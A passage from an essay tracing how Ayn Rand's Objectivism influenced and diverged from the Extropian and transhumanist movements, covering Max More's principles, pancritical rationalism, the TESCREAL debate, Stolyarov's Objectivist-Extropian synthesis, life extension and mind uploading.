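In 1993 More wrote in *Extropy* that many of his readers had tried to emulate characters in the novels of Rand and Robert Heinlein, and he recommended this for self-improvement. He thought that telling oneself to be independent does little good, but that in times of opposition the image of Howard Roark "will stiffen our resolve and independence". Murnane, who quotes the passage, thinks it echoes Rand's theory of art, in which a novel shows a goal in concrete form rather than teaching it.

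This is direct evidence that a transhumanist leader drew on Rand and expected his readers to know her, but not that he accepted her philosophy. More mentioned Heinlein's characters alongside hers, and Mark Cuban drew the same kind of courage from *The Fountainhead* with no interest in becoming posthuman.

The reading lists show a longer commitment. In 1997 More emailed subscribers a list to accompany his statement of Extropian principles, and *Atlas Shrugged* was among the ten books he considered most important. A longer list, arranged by subject, included Rand's essay collection *Capitalism: The Unknown Ideal* and work by Branden, who had broken with her in 1968. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) still lists *Atlas Shrugged* in its first ten books and a book by Branden under psychology, but it omits *Capitalism*, and Rand's name appears only under fiction.

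More warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement with it or its author. The rest of the ten include Richard Dawkins on genes, Paul Churchland on the brain, Drexler on nanotechnology, Moravec on robots and the economist Julian Simon on why resources will not run out. Someone who read all ten would have learned far more about science and technology than about Objectivism.

Journalists noticed Rand's influence early. Ed Regis attended the 1994 conference, and his Wired article that October, "Meet the Extropians", made the group much better known. According to Murnane, Regis mentioned the influence of Rand's idea of man as a "heroic being". The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that members had their own handshake and greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!" It listed the ideas of Rand and Hayek as ingredients of Extropianism, along with Nietzsche, chaos theory, comic books and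 cryonics.

Goertzel thinks it "not too inaccurate" to call More's creed a mix of Rand's individualism and Nietzsche's rejection of ordinary morality. That may be true of More, but the two other Extropians whose politics Goertzel explains became libertarians for different reasons. Sasha Chislenko, who designed software that recommends products to shoppers, grew up under the Soviet government and concluded that all government was almost entirely evil. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist, traced his views partly to his childhood. His parents tried to help him through a long spell of exhaustion, but he recovered only when they let him run his own life. He concluded that governments fail for the same reason well-meaning parents do.

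Not everyone on the list had read Rand. In May 1998 a member named Mark Crosby wrote that he had never read any Objectivist work and was mostly attracted to the free-market politics that seemed to follow from it. Daniel Ust, a committed defender of Rand who posted as Technotranscendence (1998), replied in *Objectivism and Extropianism* with a patient outline of each branch of her system. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More), written later, refers to "a small contingent of Ayn Rand-inspired transhumanists" who still accept her theory of knowledge.

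### More's case against Rand's theory of knowledge

In a talk at the 1994 conference, More explained why he did not accept Objectivism. He praised its opposition to blind faith and unquestioned authority, and its advice to check one's premises. But he said that Rand and too many of her disciples had become "true believers". He thought this had happened because Rand insisted that her system was complete and must be accepted whole or not at all, and because she had built it on foundations that nobody was allowed to question.

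Philosophers call the second feature foundationalism. Any reason you give for a belief can itself be questioned, so the reasons must either go on for ever, go round in a circle, or stop at something that needs no further support. Foundationalists say they stop. For Rand, they stop at the evidence of the senses and at three "axiomatic concepts": existence, identity (a thing is what it is) and consciousness. She defends the axioms by arguing that anyone who denies them has to rely on them. For example, someone who says that nothing exists is assuming at least a speaker and a statement.

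More replied that religious believers have made exactly parallel statements, with "God" or "The Bible" in place of the axioms. The comparison is unfair to Rand's axioms, because an atheist can deny God without assuming that God exists, while it is hard to deny that anything exists without assuming that something does.

His charge is stronger against the rest of the system. Rand's argument from "existence exists" to laissez-faire has many steps, and many of them are disputed. A follower who thinks every step is as certain as the first will treat disagreement about a later one as an attack on reason. Peikoff's quarrel with Kelley followed much the same pattern.

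More's alternative was pancritical rationalism, a theory that the philosopher William Bartley developed from the work of Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists never prove a theory. They propose it as a guess, try to refute it, and keep it as long as it survives. Bartley applied this method to every belief, including the belief in reason.

Bartley was trying to solve an old problem. Most of those who had considered it conceded that nobody can rationally justify being rational, because any such argument already assumes that arguments count. The rationalist then seems to begin with an act of faith, and a religious believer can claim the right to do the same. Bartley dropped the demand for justification. On his account, people are rational if they hold all their beliefs open to criticism. They can hold this rule open to criticism too, so it meets its own standard.

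Suppose an Extropian believes a certain pill slows ageing. A foundationalist would trace the belief back through the studies to what somebody observed. A pancritical rationalist would ask what could show the belief to be wrong, such as a trial in which people who took the pill aged no more slowly than others, and would keep it only while it passed such tests. If a trial went against the pill, the Extropian could also question the trial, because no result is beyond criticism. The foundationalist and the pancritical rationalist might read the same studies and reach the same verdict. They would differ more over a doctrine such as laissez-faire, which the pancritical rationalist must be ready to give up.

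Members of the email list argued about this for years. One objected in *Comments on the FAQ*, an April 1999 post, that anyone who makes openness to criticism the test of a belief has chosen a new foundation. In an exchange preserved in *The meaning of Life* (More, 1997), Gregor Houston complained that reason can be criticised only by using reason, which looks circular. Ust was the most persistent critic. In *The Triumph of Reason over Sophistry*, he argued that a pancritical rationalist who rejects a theory because it contradicts observation has brought experience in "through the back door" as a foundation.

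Ust's objection succeeds only if observations are beyond question. Bartley's followers don't claim this, and they can reject an observation after finding a fault in the instrument. Logic is a harder case for them, because criticising an idea usually means showing that it contradicts itself or something else we accept, so nobody can criticise the rule against contradiction without using it. This argument is close to Rand's defence of her axioms. It suggests that a few principles really are unavoidable, but it doesn't justify the long series of conclusions she drew from them.

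More was probably wrong to blame dogmatism so much on foundationalism. Kelley is also a foundationalist, and wrote a book defending the evidence of the senses, yet he holds that Objectivism is open to revision. More came close to conceding the point in a November 2000 email, *Rationalism* (More, 2000), in which he told a list member not to judge all rationalists by "the official Randians", and distinguished them from Kelley's followers, whom he thought less dogmatic. The claim that the system is finished seems to contribute more to dogmatism than the axioms do. More said in 1994 that Extropians had never claimed their thought was complete or closed.

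### From "spontaneous order" to "open society"

More kept his word and revised his principles repeatedly. The changes show which of Rand's ideas the movement dropped and which it kept.

| | 1995 (version 2.6) | 1998 (version 3.0) | 2003 (version 3.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Perpetual Progress |
| Improving oneself | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
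| Outlook | Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Society | Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Open Society |
| Added in 1998 | – | Self-Direction, Rational Thinking | Self-Direction, Rational Thinking |

"Spontaneous order" is Hayek's term for an arrangement that nobody designed, such as a language or a market. In the 1995 version, More defends it with Hayek's argument that prices convey more information than any planner could know. He goes further than Hayek by saying that society is "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a network of independent agents who coordinate through trade.

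Hughes attributes this principle to both Hayek and Rand, and describes it as the belief that an anarchistic market creates order while the state destroys it. That description only half fits Rand, who shared the hostility to planners but rejected anarchism. A more obvious source for the Extropians' anarchism was the economist David Friedman, Milton Friedman's son, who proposed that private firms should sell people protection and law. Morrow wrote about the idea in "Privately Produced Law", published in *Extropy* in 1991.

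Rand had attacked this kind of proposal in her essay "The Nature of Government". She thought that rights need a single final authority to enforce them. She imagined a man who suspects his neighbour of theft and sends his own police to the neighbour's house, where a rival firm's police do not recognise their authority. Friedman answers that the firms would agree on an arbitrator in advance, because fighting is expensive. On the most radical part of their politics, the early Extropians were following Friedman, whom Rand would have opposed.

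In 1998 More replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", a phrase from the title of Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that anyone who tries to build an ideal state must concentrate power in a few hands, and that reformers should improve institutions piece by piece and watch for mistakes. More adopted this argument and some of its vocabulary, writing that social engineering "should be piecemeal", that Extropians avoid plans for a perfect society, and that they could pursue their goals under many kinds of open government but not under a theocracy or a dictatorship. He also dropped the term "free market", which he had used several times in 1995, and credited "an effective economic system" with conserving resources instead of "the market price system".

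The change that Murnane describes, from Rand and Hayek to Popper, came in 1998, five years before the text Murnane uses to illustrate it. It affected the principle, but Popper did not replace the other two on the reading list. The 1995 list has neither Hayek nor Popper, while the 1998 list has both and keeps *Atlas Shrugged*. More seems to have kept his belief in markets and added an argument for openness. Hughes noticed that the recommended economics books still pointed towards a society without a state.

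More stopped treating laissez-faire as a matter of principle, as Objectivists do. In 1998 he wrote that Extropians see law and government as means to happiness and progress, and that they do not attach themselves "to any particular laws or economic structures as ultimate ends". Rand defended laissez-faire as the only system that respects rights, whether or not another might produce more progress. On More's new view, an Extropian could support a public health service if it made a society more open and inventive.

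His ethics, however, stayed close to hers. Under "Self-Direction", a principle he added in 1998, he asks for "trade not domination" and describes benevolence as a disposition to help others, not "an obligation to sacrifice our interests". Rand drew the same line between kindness and altruism. He does not mention her there, and other individualists have said similar things, but she is a likely source, since he had put her novel among his first ten books. Hughes reads the 1998 version as a departure from Rand's enlightened selfishness because he insists there that liberty must come with personal responsibility, but the difference is small, since Rand's heroes also blame nobody else for their failures.

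In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) moved further from a creed. He now wrote about what "extropy" involves instead of what "Extropians" believe, and he explained that "we" meant anyone who happened to agree. He added that the principles were not meant to be a complete philosophy of life, because the world did not need "another totalistic dogma". He did not name Objectivism, but he had made the same criticism of it in 1994. Others wanted to combine Objectivism with Extropian thought, and in 2004 The Rational Argumentator's *The Objectivist-Extropian Synthesis* proposed a way to do so.

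### Hughes and the World Transhumanist Association

Hughes thought that the Extropians' politics would keep transhumanism small. He described the movement as the product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism". A poll of the email list in February and March 2002 found that more than 80 per cent of Extropians were male and more than half were under 30. He reported that women had left the list and complained of an adolescent and aggressive style of argument. Paulina Borsook had accused More of selfishness and elitism in an online debate in 1996.

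His main objection was practical. People who worry about new technologies want to know whether they will be safe and who will be able to afford them, and a libertarian who cares only about individual liberty has little to say to them. Hughes also thought the Extropians would have to change if they entered politics. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and More's wife, announced a political action group to oppose restrictions on biotechnology. But the state pays for much of the stem-cell research that such groups campaign for. Hughes was not neutral, since he wanted a left-wing transhumanism, but the objection about public funding had already given technology libertarians trouble in the 1990s.

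Hughes also compares the Extropians' hopes with the collapse that follows the strike in *Atlas Shrugged*. Many Extropians expected a "Singularity", a sudden break in history caused by machines more intelligent than humans. Hughes says the Singularity would lift up those who had kept pace with the technology and "most likely" wipe out everyone else.

Goertzel cited an exchange between Moravec and the critic Mark Dery. When Dery asked about the social effects of advanced robots, Moravec answered that these were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and what mattered in the long run was what survived. Goertzel found this hard to reconcile with More's picture of a superior being who radiates benevolence, and considered the contradiction Extropianism's "core weakness".

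The indifference in Moravec's answer has more to do with evolution, in which a species no longer matters once it has died out. It does not reflect the views of Rand, who thought every person is an end in themselves and would have rejected the idea that present lives matter only for what comes after them. Galt's strikers also intend to go back to the world.

People who disliked this kind of talk could instead join the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and Pearce founded in 1998, though Hughes dates it to 1997. Some two dozen or more Europeans and Americans, including Max More, worked on its founding documents, and the first drafts appeared in 1999. The Transhumanist Declaration warns that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could destroy intelligent life. It calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", supports the well-being of all beings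 that can feel, including animals, and endorses no political party.

The association also published answers to common questions, including whether only the rich would benefit from enhancement. It replied that banning enhancement would be misguided, but that a society which found the resulting inequality unacceptable could tax and redistribute, and might even cover genetic enhancements through social security. Rand would have called such redistribution a demand that some people live for others. The association did not recommend the policy but treated it as a legitimate choice, which no Objectivist could do.

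By 2002 the association had about 1,500 basic members, and the Extropy Institute had affiliated with it. The Extropians had changed less than their principles. In the 2002 poll, 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 per cent chose other positions, which Hughes says mostly favoured a minimal state. He gives no sample size, and people who answer polls on an email list are likely to be its keenest members. Even so, the Extropians seem to have been far more libertarian than the technology founders Broockman and colleagues surveyed.

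The poll can't show how many of the 56 per cent were followers of Rand, who disowned both labels. In his later account of transhumanism, More says that perhaps most transhumanists were broadly libertarian until the end of the 1990s. He writes that liberal democrats became "just as well recognized" over the following decade or so. The association began with no commitment to Rand or to markets, so this change probably came more from new members joining than from existing members changing their views.

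### Yudkowsky on closed systems

Yudkowsky took the argument about Rand from the Extropian list into the discussion of AI. By 2000 he was designing a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own code until it surpassed human intelligence, and discussions on his own email list had led to the Singularity Institute's founding. He later became one of the best-known people to warn that such a machine could kill everyone. He also wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking, first for the blog Overcoming Bias and then for its successor, LessWrong.

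As a young man, Yudkowsky disagreed with More about whether reason has a foundation. More had written to the list that it has none and asked whether that destroys rationalism. In *The foundation of reason*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that reason "WAS without foundation" and offered an extract from a forthcoming work that tried to ground logic in conscious experience.

In "Guardians of Ayn Rand" (2007), Yudkowsky asks how a novelist who praised defiance of authority came to preside over a circle that expelled dissenters. In his account, Rand wrote a book that people loved, her admirers competed to praise her, and she enjoyed the praise too much to stop them. She then used her power over them to punish disagreement. He blames this process rather than her axioms. He points out that her official followers themselves describe Objectivism as a "closed system."

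Yudkowsky contrasts this with science, in which young physicists hope to overturn the work of their heroes, as Einstein overturned Newton's. Rand admired Aristotle, but Yudkowsky complains that she ignored later advances in reasoning, such as probability theory and the study of cognitive bias. The criticism is a little harsh, because psychologists ran the most famous experiments on bias in the 1970s, after she had published most of her system. Her followers don't have this excuse. If the philosophy is closed, they can use the findings but can never make them part of Objectivism.

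More and Yudkowsky agree that Rand's philosophy of reason became a cult around her, but Yudkowsky explains it better. Groups without axioms have also worshipped their founders, and Kelley shows that a foundationalist need not do so. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on Rand. His essay belongs to a sequence about how any admiring group can go wrong, and in it he hardly criticizes rational self-interest or laissez-faire. Rand is a vivid example because she claimed to stand for reason, as his readers did. Critics have since called his community a cult too.

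### The TESCREAL argument

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (First Monday, April 2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres place the Extropians near the start of a much longer history. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism (belief in a coming Singularity), modern cosmism (a philosophy of expansion into space), rationalism (Yudkowsky's community), effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

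Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share founders, and all descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task. People who expect it to bring utopia and people who fear it will cause extinction both treat building it as the most important project in the world. Gebru and Torres say that both views shift attention from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and environmental damage, to imagined futures that can be used to excuse almost anything.

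The history of the Extropian list supports their claim about people. More ends his 1998 principles by thanking "Nicholas Bostrom" for comments on the drafts. Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association that year and later became a leading writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky moved from the same list to the Singularity Institute and LessWrong.

Critics reply that people can know each other without sharing a doctrine. Ozy Brennan, in the magazine Asterisk, objected that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one "monolithic" movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept highly polemical and said it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

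Hughes, who had criticised the Extropians more sharply than almost anyone else in the movement, also rejected the TESCREAL bundle. He and Eli Sennesh called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together mutually exclusive positions. He had spent years arguing that transhumanists could be socialists, liberals or libertarians, and the acronym erases those differences.

The claim about eugenics is the most serious part of the argument. Murnane reports Bostrom's answer that states ran the old programmes and violated individual rights, while transhumanists want people to choose for themselves. More had taken the same position in 1995, when he rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole". Hughes writes that More pointed to his movement's individualism when critics associated it with fascism. Gebru and Torres regard this voluntary approach as a new eugenics rather than a break with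 the old one. They have a point if millions of private choices would produce the same contempt for disabled people that the state programmes did, but choosing for oneself is still very different from sterilising someone by force.

Gebru and Torres could prove every link between the Extropians and today's AI companies without showing that anyone had read *Atlas Shrugged*, and their critics could refute the bundle without mentioning Rand. She would also fit badly into the bundle, because her individualism conflicts with state eugenics. Some effective altruists also believe that well-off people have a duty to give much of their income to strangers, the kind of duty she rejected as altruism.

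## Whether Objectivism supports transhumanism

By 2003 Max More had stopped treating free markets as a principle of Extropianism. In 2004 Gennady Stolyarov, an actuary and science fiction novelist, argued in "The Objectivist-Extropian Synthesis" that Extropians and Objectivists needed each other. The essay appears in The Rational Argumentator, a magazine he edits. He thought the two groups had stayed apart mainly because each misunderstood the other.

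A follower of Rand might conclude that people are allowed to enhance themselves, have good reason to, or ought to. Stolyarov makes the strongest of these claims, writing that Rand's system makes the continual removal of human limits "a moral imperative".

### Stolyarov's synthesis

Stolyarov does not number his argument, but it has five steps:

1. Each person's own life is their highest value.
2. Animals adapt to their surroundings, while people live by changing theirs. Rand calls the virtue of doing this productiveness, "the road of man's unlimited achievement".
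3. Disease, slow learning and ageing are obstacles too, and people should overcome them in the same way.
4. Death ends a person's life, and with it everything that person could value or achieve.
5. People who value their lives should therefore try to defeat ageing.

Rand states the first two steps almost word for word. Stolyarov then extends the argument from people's surroundings to their bodies. This is reasonable, at least for medicine, since Roark lists anaesthesia among the great inventions. People can also extend the argument this way without Rand. *Technology defeating death* (Chiodo, 2026) describes a wider shift in Western research towards treating ageing and death as engineering problems.

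The conclusion is less secure, because Rand did not think that living well meant postponing death for as long as possible. In Galt's words, "Achieving life is not the equivalent of avoiding death." By Rand's standard, it would be hard to justify refusing a safe pill that cost a month's wages and added thirty healthy years. But her ethics would not require a composer to give up her savings, and the ten years she needs to finish an opera, for a treatment with one chance in a hundred of working. Stolyarov gives Objectivists a good reason to welcome treatments for ageing, but he does not show that they have a duty to put the search for them above their other work.

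He illustrates the value of a longer life with someone who reads a book a day and wants to finish a library of 100,000 books. That person would read 36,500 books in a hundred years and would need about 274 years to finish the library.

Stolyarov thought such lifespans might soon be possible. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey had named seven main causes of ageing and estimated that, with enough scientific attention, researchers could reverse it in about thirty years. They would not need a complete cure at first, as long as each treatment kept people alive until the next one. In a 2016 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Stolyarov cited a later estimate by de Grey of about a 50 per cent chance of success within 20 to 25 years, given proper funding. The forecast date had slipped from about 2034 to between 2036 and 2041, but the philosophical argument does not depend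 on either forecast.

Stolyarov also claims that all seven of More's 2003 principles fit Objectivism perfectly. He pairs six of them with something in Rand's work but does not separately discuss the seventh, Intelligent Technology, which Rand's praise of industry easily covers.

| Extropian principle | Stolyarov's match in Rand | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Progress | Productiveness | Well, if the body is one of the things to improve |
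| Self-Direction | Living by one's own judgement, free from force | Well |
| Rational Thinking | Reason as the only means of knowledge | Partly: More rejected her belief in unquestionable foundations |
| Open Society | Laissez-faire capitalism | Partly: More no longer insisted on any economic system |
| Practical Optimism | Pride | Loosely: pride concerns one's character, optimism one's prospects |
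| Self-Transformation | The trader principle and honesty | Loosely: the principle is mainly about improving oneself |

The Objectivist "benevolent universe premise" is a better match for Practical Optimism. In a lecture that Murnane quotes, Peikoff explains it as the view that people who think and act rationally can achieve their values and, barring accidents, will.

The disagreement over Rational Thinking matters more than Stolyarov allows. He quotes More's statement that his principles are not presented as certain truths, and concludes that they can be added to Rand's system without conflict. But More wanted people to keep re-examining even their intellectual standards. An Objectivist can use More's principles as practical advice but cannot adopt the theory of knowledge behind them.

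Some transhumanists did not want such an alliance. Mark Plus, a member of the Immortality Institute, complained that Objectivists organised their lives around "heroism", "self-esteem" and "romantic love", which distracted them from the real problem of staying alive. Stolyarov answered that people without self-esteem were unlikely to find the confidence to fight death. This is a fair point about motivation, but Mark Plus had noticed that Objectivists wrote many more essays about heroes than about ageing, although they held life to be the highest value.

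### The immortal robot

Rand's ethics seems to contain an argument against defeating death. In "The Objectivist Ethics," she says an immortal, indestructible robot could not have values, because nothing could damage or change it, so it would have nothing to gain or lose. According to Stolyarov, Objectivists who oppose transhumanism often cite this passage to argue against life extension.

A reader put the resulting dilemma to the Atlas Society. If Objectivists used technology to become immortal, they would lose the ability to value anything, but if they refused it, they would fail to treat life as their highest value. The society's *Immortality and Value* (2011) answers that Rand meant something much stronger than an indefinite lifespan. Her robot cannot die and does not have to do anything to keep existing. A person who was immortal in this sense would have to be able to survive in the heart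 of a star. The article argues that no technology could produce such a being, because anything as complex as a living thing needs energy and faces some danger.

Stolyarov makes the same distinction in his IEET article. People who had stopped ageing would still need treatment, and could refuse it. They could die in a car or plane crash. If they lived for many thousands of years, they would have to worry about ice ages and asteroids. He adds that some animals already show almost no ageing, and asks whether the lives of rational beings would have less value than ours if those beings had evolved from tortoises.

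People who never aged could still die. If each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident every year, they would live 2,000 years on average. About 37 per cent would reach that age, and fewer than 1 in 100 would reach 10,000. They could improve their chances with safer transport or fewer wars, but they would still have to act to protect their lives, as people do now. Rand's argument requires only that death be possible, so it gives Objectivists no reason to oppose longer life.

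Others have different reasons for not wanting to live for ever. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious, because a person with a settled character would eventually run out of things worth wanting. Philosophy Now's *Who Wants to Live Forever* presents the transhumanists as opponents of this view. Murnane also does not want to live for ever, and thinks life has meaning because it is limited. These arguments have less force against a cure for ageing than against a life that nobody can end, since people who grew tired of life could stop the treatment.

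Rand may have been wrong about the robot. The best-known criticism is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "On the Randian Argument" (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick objects that Rand begs the question by assuming that only living things can be harmed.

Stolyarov goes further and imagines an indestructible being with a human mind. It could still enjoy music, invent games, or paint a picture for the satisfaction of seeing its idea take shape. If it spent a century on a symphony and could not finish it, it would have lost something it wanted, although its existence was never in danger. Rand might reply that the being inherited its wants from mortal creatures, which pleasure and pain originally helped to survive, but it would still have those wants.

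Nozick also asked why choosing to live should commit people to their own survival as the ultimate end, rather than, for example, to the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Objectivists reply that any other ultimate end, if followed consistently, would lead to death. This reply would still apply to people who did not age, because they could die, but not to the robot, which could pursue any end without risking death.

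Stolyarov agrees with several sympathetic readers of Rand, including Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen (who published a reply to Nozick in 1978), that people should aim to flourish and not only to survive. He thinks the robot could flourish too. But if it can, values do not depend on the possibility of death, and Rand loses her main argument for treating life as the highest value. Since his own synthesis starts from that premise, he would do better to rely on the Atlas Society's answer, which leaves it intact.

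Stolyarov had imagined something close to Rand's robot. His synthesis quotes a passage from his novel *Eden against the Colossus* in which injuries heal almost instantly, so governments and criminals can no longer threaten people. He presents this as the final victory of reason and freedom. However, Rand's case against force depends on the harm it does to people who must act on their own judgement to live. People whom nobody could hurt would have little need for her theory of rights. The robot argument applies to this kind of future, but not to a longer life in an ordinary body.

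### Fixed human nature

Some Objectivists oppose enhancement. Rand held that everything acts according to its nature, and they infer from this that human nature is fixed and includes a limited lifespan. Stolyarov replies that they have misread Rand, who thought that reason and the power to choose to use it were essential to human beings. Someone who stopped ageing, he argues, would keep both and lose only a weakness that people share with most animals.

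His reply needs a small correction. In Rand's theory of concepts, a definition states a thing's essential characteristic, but the thing's nature includes all its characteristics. Ageing is therefore part of human nature even if it does not define it. The objection still fails, because people change a thing by learning how its nature works. Short sight is part of the nature of some eyes, and glasses do not violate that nature. A drug that slowed ageing would likewise work because of what human cells are like.

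It is harder to say whether Objectivism supports more radical changes. Max More defined transhumanism as seeking the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form", while Rand's standard of value is "man's survival qua man". Rand meant the survival of a rational being, so her standard would cover a posthuman who still had to think in order to live. It would not cover a being that acquired all the knowledge it needed automatically, because Rand's virtues are for beings that can fail to think.

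Rand's psychology also conflicts with attempts to improve people's characters. She believed that people are born with a blank mind and that their own thinking determines what they later feel. Murnane mentions the ethicist Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents have a moral obligation to screen embryos for flaws such as a disposition to violence. If Rand was right, embryos have no such disposition. She was probably wrong, because genes influence temperament, but her followers would have to give up part of her account of the mind to accept Savulescu's proposal.

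Another transhumanist aim is what the philosopher David Pearce calls "super happiness", which Philosophy Now describes as raising humanity's usual level of well-being. Rand considered happiness the reward for living by the right values. She might have welcomed a cure for depression, because depression stops people from enjoying what they have achieved. But if a treatment made people content whatever they did, she would probably have regarded their happiness as unearned.

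### Uploading a mind

Murnane quotes Nick Bostrom's description of how uploading might work. Researchers would first scan a brain in great detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and imaging them with powerful microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and run a model of it on a supercomputer. If it worked, the original mind would continue as software, with its memory and personality intact. The uploaded mind could control a robot body or live in a virtual world.

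Rand rejected any split between mind and body. In his speech, Galt complains that moralists have "cut man in two" by setting a supernatural soul against a worthless body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Rand was not a dualist in any part of her philosophy, and that by "soul" she meant the mind or the human spirit, not something that outlives the body. This poses a difficulty for Murnane, who thinks transhumanism depends on the idea that the mind could exist in another form. Murnane responds that Rand opposed dualism because it devalued the mind. Galt's speech also describes the body as a machine and the mind as its driver.

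The solution does not work, because Rand could consider the mind the most important part of a person and still think that it cannot exist without a living body. Galt's description of the mind as the body's driver is a figure of speech, and Rand's explicit doctrine suggests that a mind cannot change bodies as a driver changes cars.

But Murnane did not need to concede that uploading depends on dualism. Bostrom's procedure assumes that the physical organisation of the brain produces the mind, and that the same organisation would produce it in another material, so no soul has to be moved. A person who rejects dualism can accept or reject this assumption. Rand's opposition to the split between mind and body therefore does not determine whether Objectivism rules out uploading.

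Rand's ethics suggests a partial test of whether an uploaded mind could have values. The upload would have to face the possibility of ceasing to exist and act to prevent it. It could fail this test if other people maintained it forever and nothing it did affected its survival. But suppose it designed bridges to pay rent on its computer, and the owner would switch it off if it stopped paying. It would then be supporting itself by thought and trade, much as Rand says people should. The test does not show whether the upload would be conscious, which is a separate and harder question.

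An egoist would also want to know whether they would survive uploading. Suppose a scan did no damage to the brain. Once the software starts running, there are two minds that remember the same childhood, and the patient is still ageing. If the patient then dies, the copy seems little consolation to someone who wanted to go on living. Those who think that memory and personality make someone the same person might disagree. Rand tells people to value their own lives, but this does not settle whether the copy's life would be theirs. The five-step argument for defeating ageing therefore does not extend to uploading without a theory of personal identity.

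Linking minds would be even further from Rand's ideas. Kevin Warwick, the professor who operated a robotic hand through an implant in his arm, has suggested that brain implants could connect people in a network and weaken their individuality. Murnane accepts that this future is "certainly not Randian", because Rand saw each mind as separate and self-contained.

### Geddes on the changing self and dangerous technology

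Marc Geddes criticised Rand from a transhumanist perspective in a 2002 article for the website of the World Transhumanist Association. In the passages that Murnane quotes, Geddes says that Objectivism contributed to transhumanist thought, but that some of its views are too rigid. He argues that rational self-interest ignores that human nature is not fixed. Because the self is "fluid", he says, people need to consider social goals as well as individual ones.

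Life extension makes this objection stronger. Rand wanted people to plan for their whole lifespan. But a woman of 30 who expects to reach 900 may by then have forgotten her present friends and redesigned her temperament. She could reasonably ask why she should save money for someone so unlike her. Rand could answer that people already change a great deal between 20 and 70, and that they shape their own characters by their choices. This answer is good for gradual change, but weaker if technology could replace most of someone's memories and desires within a week.

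Even so, Geddes's conclusion does not follow from the fluid self alone. The woman might decide to care only about the next fifty years and adopt no social goals. Geddes could further argue that if she cares about a distant future self with whom she has little in common, it would be arbitrary not to care about other people with whom she has just as much in common. That argument would challenge Rand's belief that a person has special reason to care about her own life.

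Geddes's other objection is political. He thinks the technologies transhumanists want will become so powerful that they need "some degree of regulation" to guard against threats to human existence. In Rand's view, government exists to retaliate against those who start using force, but retaliation is useless if a laboratory has accidentally released a virus that kills most of the population.

An Objectivist could reply that knowingly exposing neighbours to a deadly risk is a threat of force, so the law may forbid it. This would cover a firm that stored smallpox in a garden shed. The argument is less helpful when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is and the government must decide whether to require tests or licences in advance. Rand's principles would put the burden of proof on the government, while Geddes would put at least some of it on the developer. He has found a gap in her politics,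 but someone could support his regulations and still accept her reasons for wanting a longer life.

### What Objectivist organisations have accepted

The economist William Thomas endorsed transhumanism more cautiously than Stolyarov did, in an answer for the Atlas Society, which treats Objectivism as open to revision. In *Transhumanism*, Thomas (2010) writes that the movement's "basic premises" are compatible with Objectivism. Transhumanists use reason to judge new technologies, want technical progress, reject mysticism and value control over one's own body and mind. He recommends them as a source of practical ideas, from diets to cryonics.

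Thomas's reservations are mostly about transhumanists' other beliefs. Some want governments to fund their favoured research. Others, he thought, were coming to believe that society must manage technology to prevent harm, which is roughly what Geddes had recommended. Thomas also feared that transhumanists were moving towards a utilitarian ethics that values all feeling beings equally, including animals, which he called "more like anti-humanism". The founders of the World Transhumanist Association had included the well-being of animals in their declaration more than a decade earlier, so he was describing an old division between the association and the Extropians rather than a change of direction.

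Thomas also objects to how transhumanists describe present-day people. Many transhumanists accept a form of evolutionary psychology in which inherited behaviour dominates people's lives, and they want to repair the "bugs". Objectivists emphasise free will and see people as already capable of heroism. Thomas says that people can welcome improvements without thinking themselves defective. Stolyarov, less careful on this point, describes present humans as a transitional stage, which is hard to reconcile with Rand's presentation of Roark and Galt as ideals.

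The Ayn Rand Institute, which regards Objectivism as closed, has also supported life extension. In its podcast episode *In Defense of Life Extension* (2023), Dan Schwartz and Nikos Sotirakopoulos discuss the physician Peter Attia's book *Outlive* and answer common arguments against extending life. The episode also refers to a 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics. The council's chairman, Leon Kass, opposed human enhancement in general, according to a passage by James Hughes that Murnane quotes.

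The two organisations can agree on this because life extension requires no change to Rand's principles. An Objectivist can judge a treatment for ageing like any other medicine. But supporting longer, healthier lives is a much more modest position than transhumanism, since many people want to reach 120 in good health without wishing to become posthuman.

### The conquest of nature

Murnane makes a broader claim than Thomas, arguing at book length that Rand's philosophy supports a vision of human beings existing beyond the naturally produced body. The argument begins with Roark, who tells his jury that the creator's concern is "the conquest of nature". Murnane asks why, if that is so, people should not build a better body.

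The evidence comes from all stages of Rand's career. In *Red Pawn*, a 1932 film treatment, a man steers a boat through a storm, and his arms work "as the wings, as the nerves of the boat". In *Atlas Shrugged*, Rand has Balph Eubank, a pretentious literary figure, complain that machines have turned people into robots. After Apollo 11 launched in 1969, she wrote of how great man is and "how safe is nature when he conquers it".

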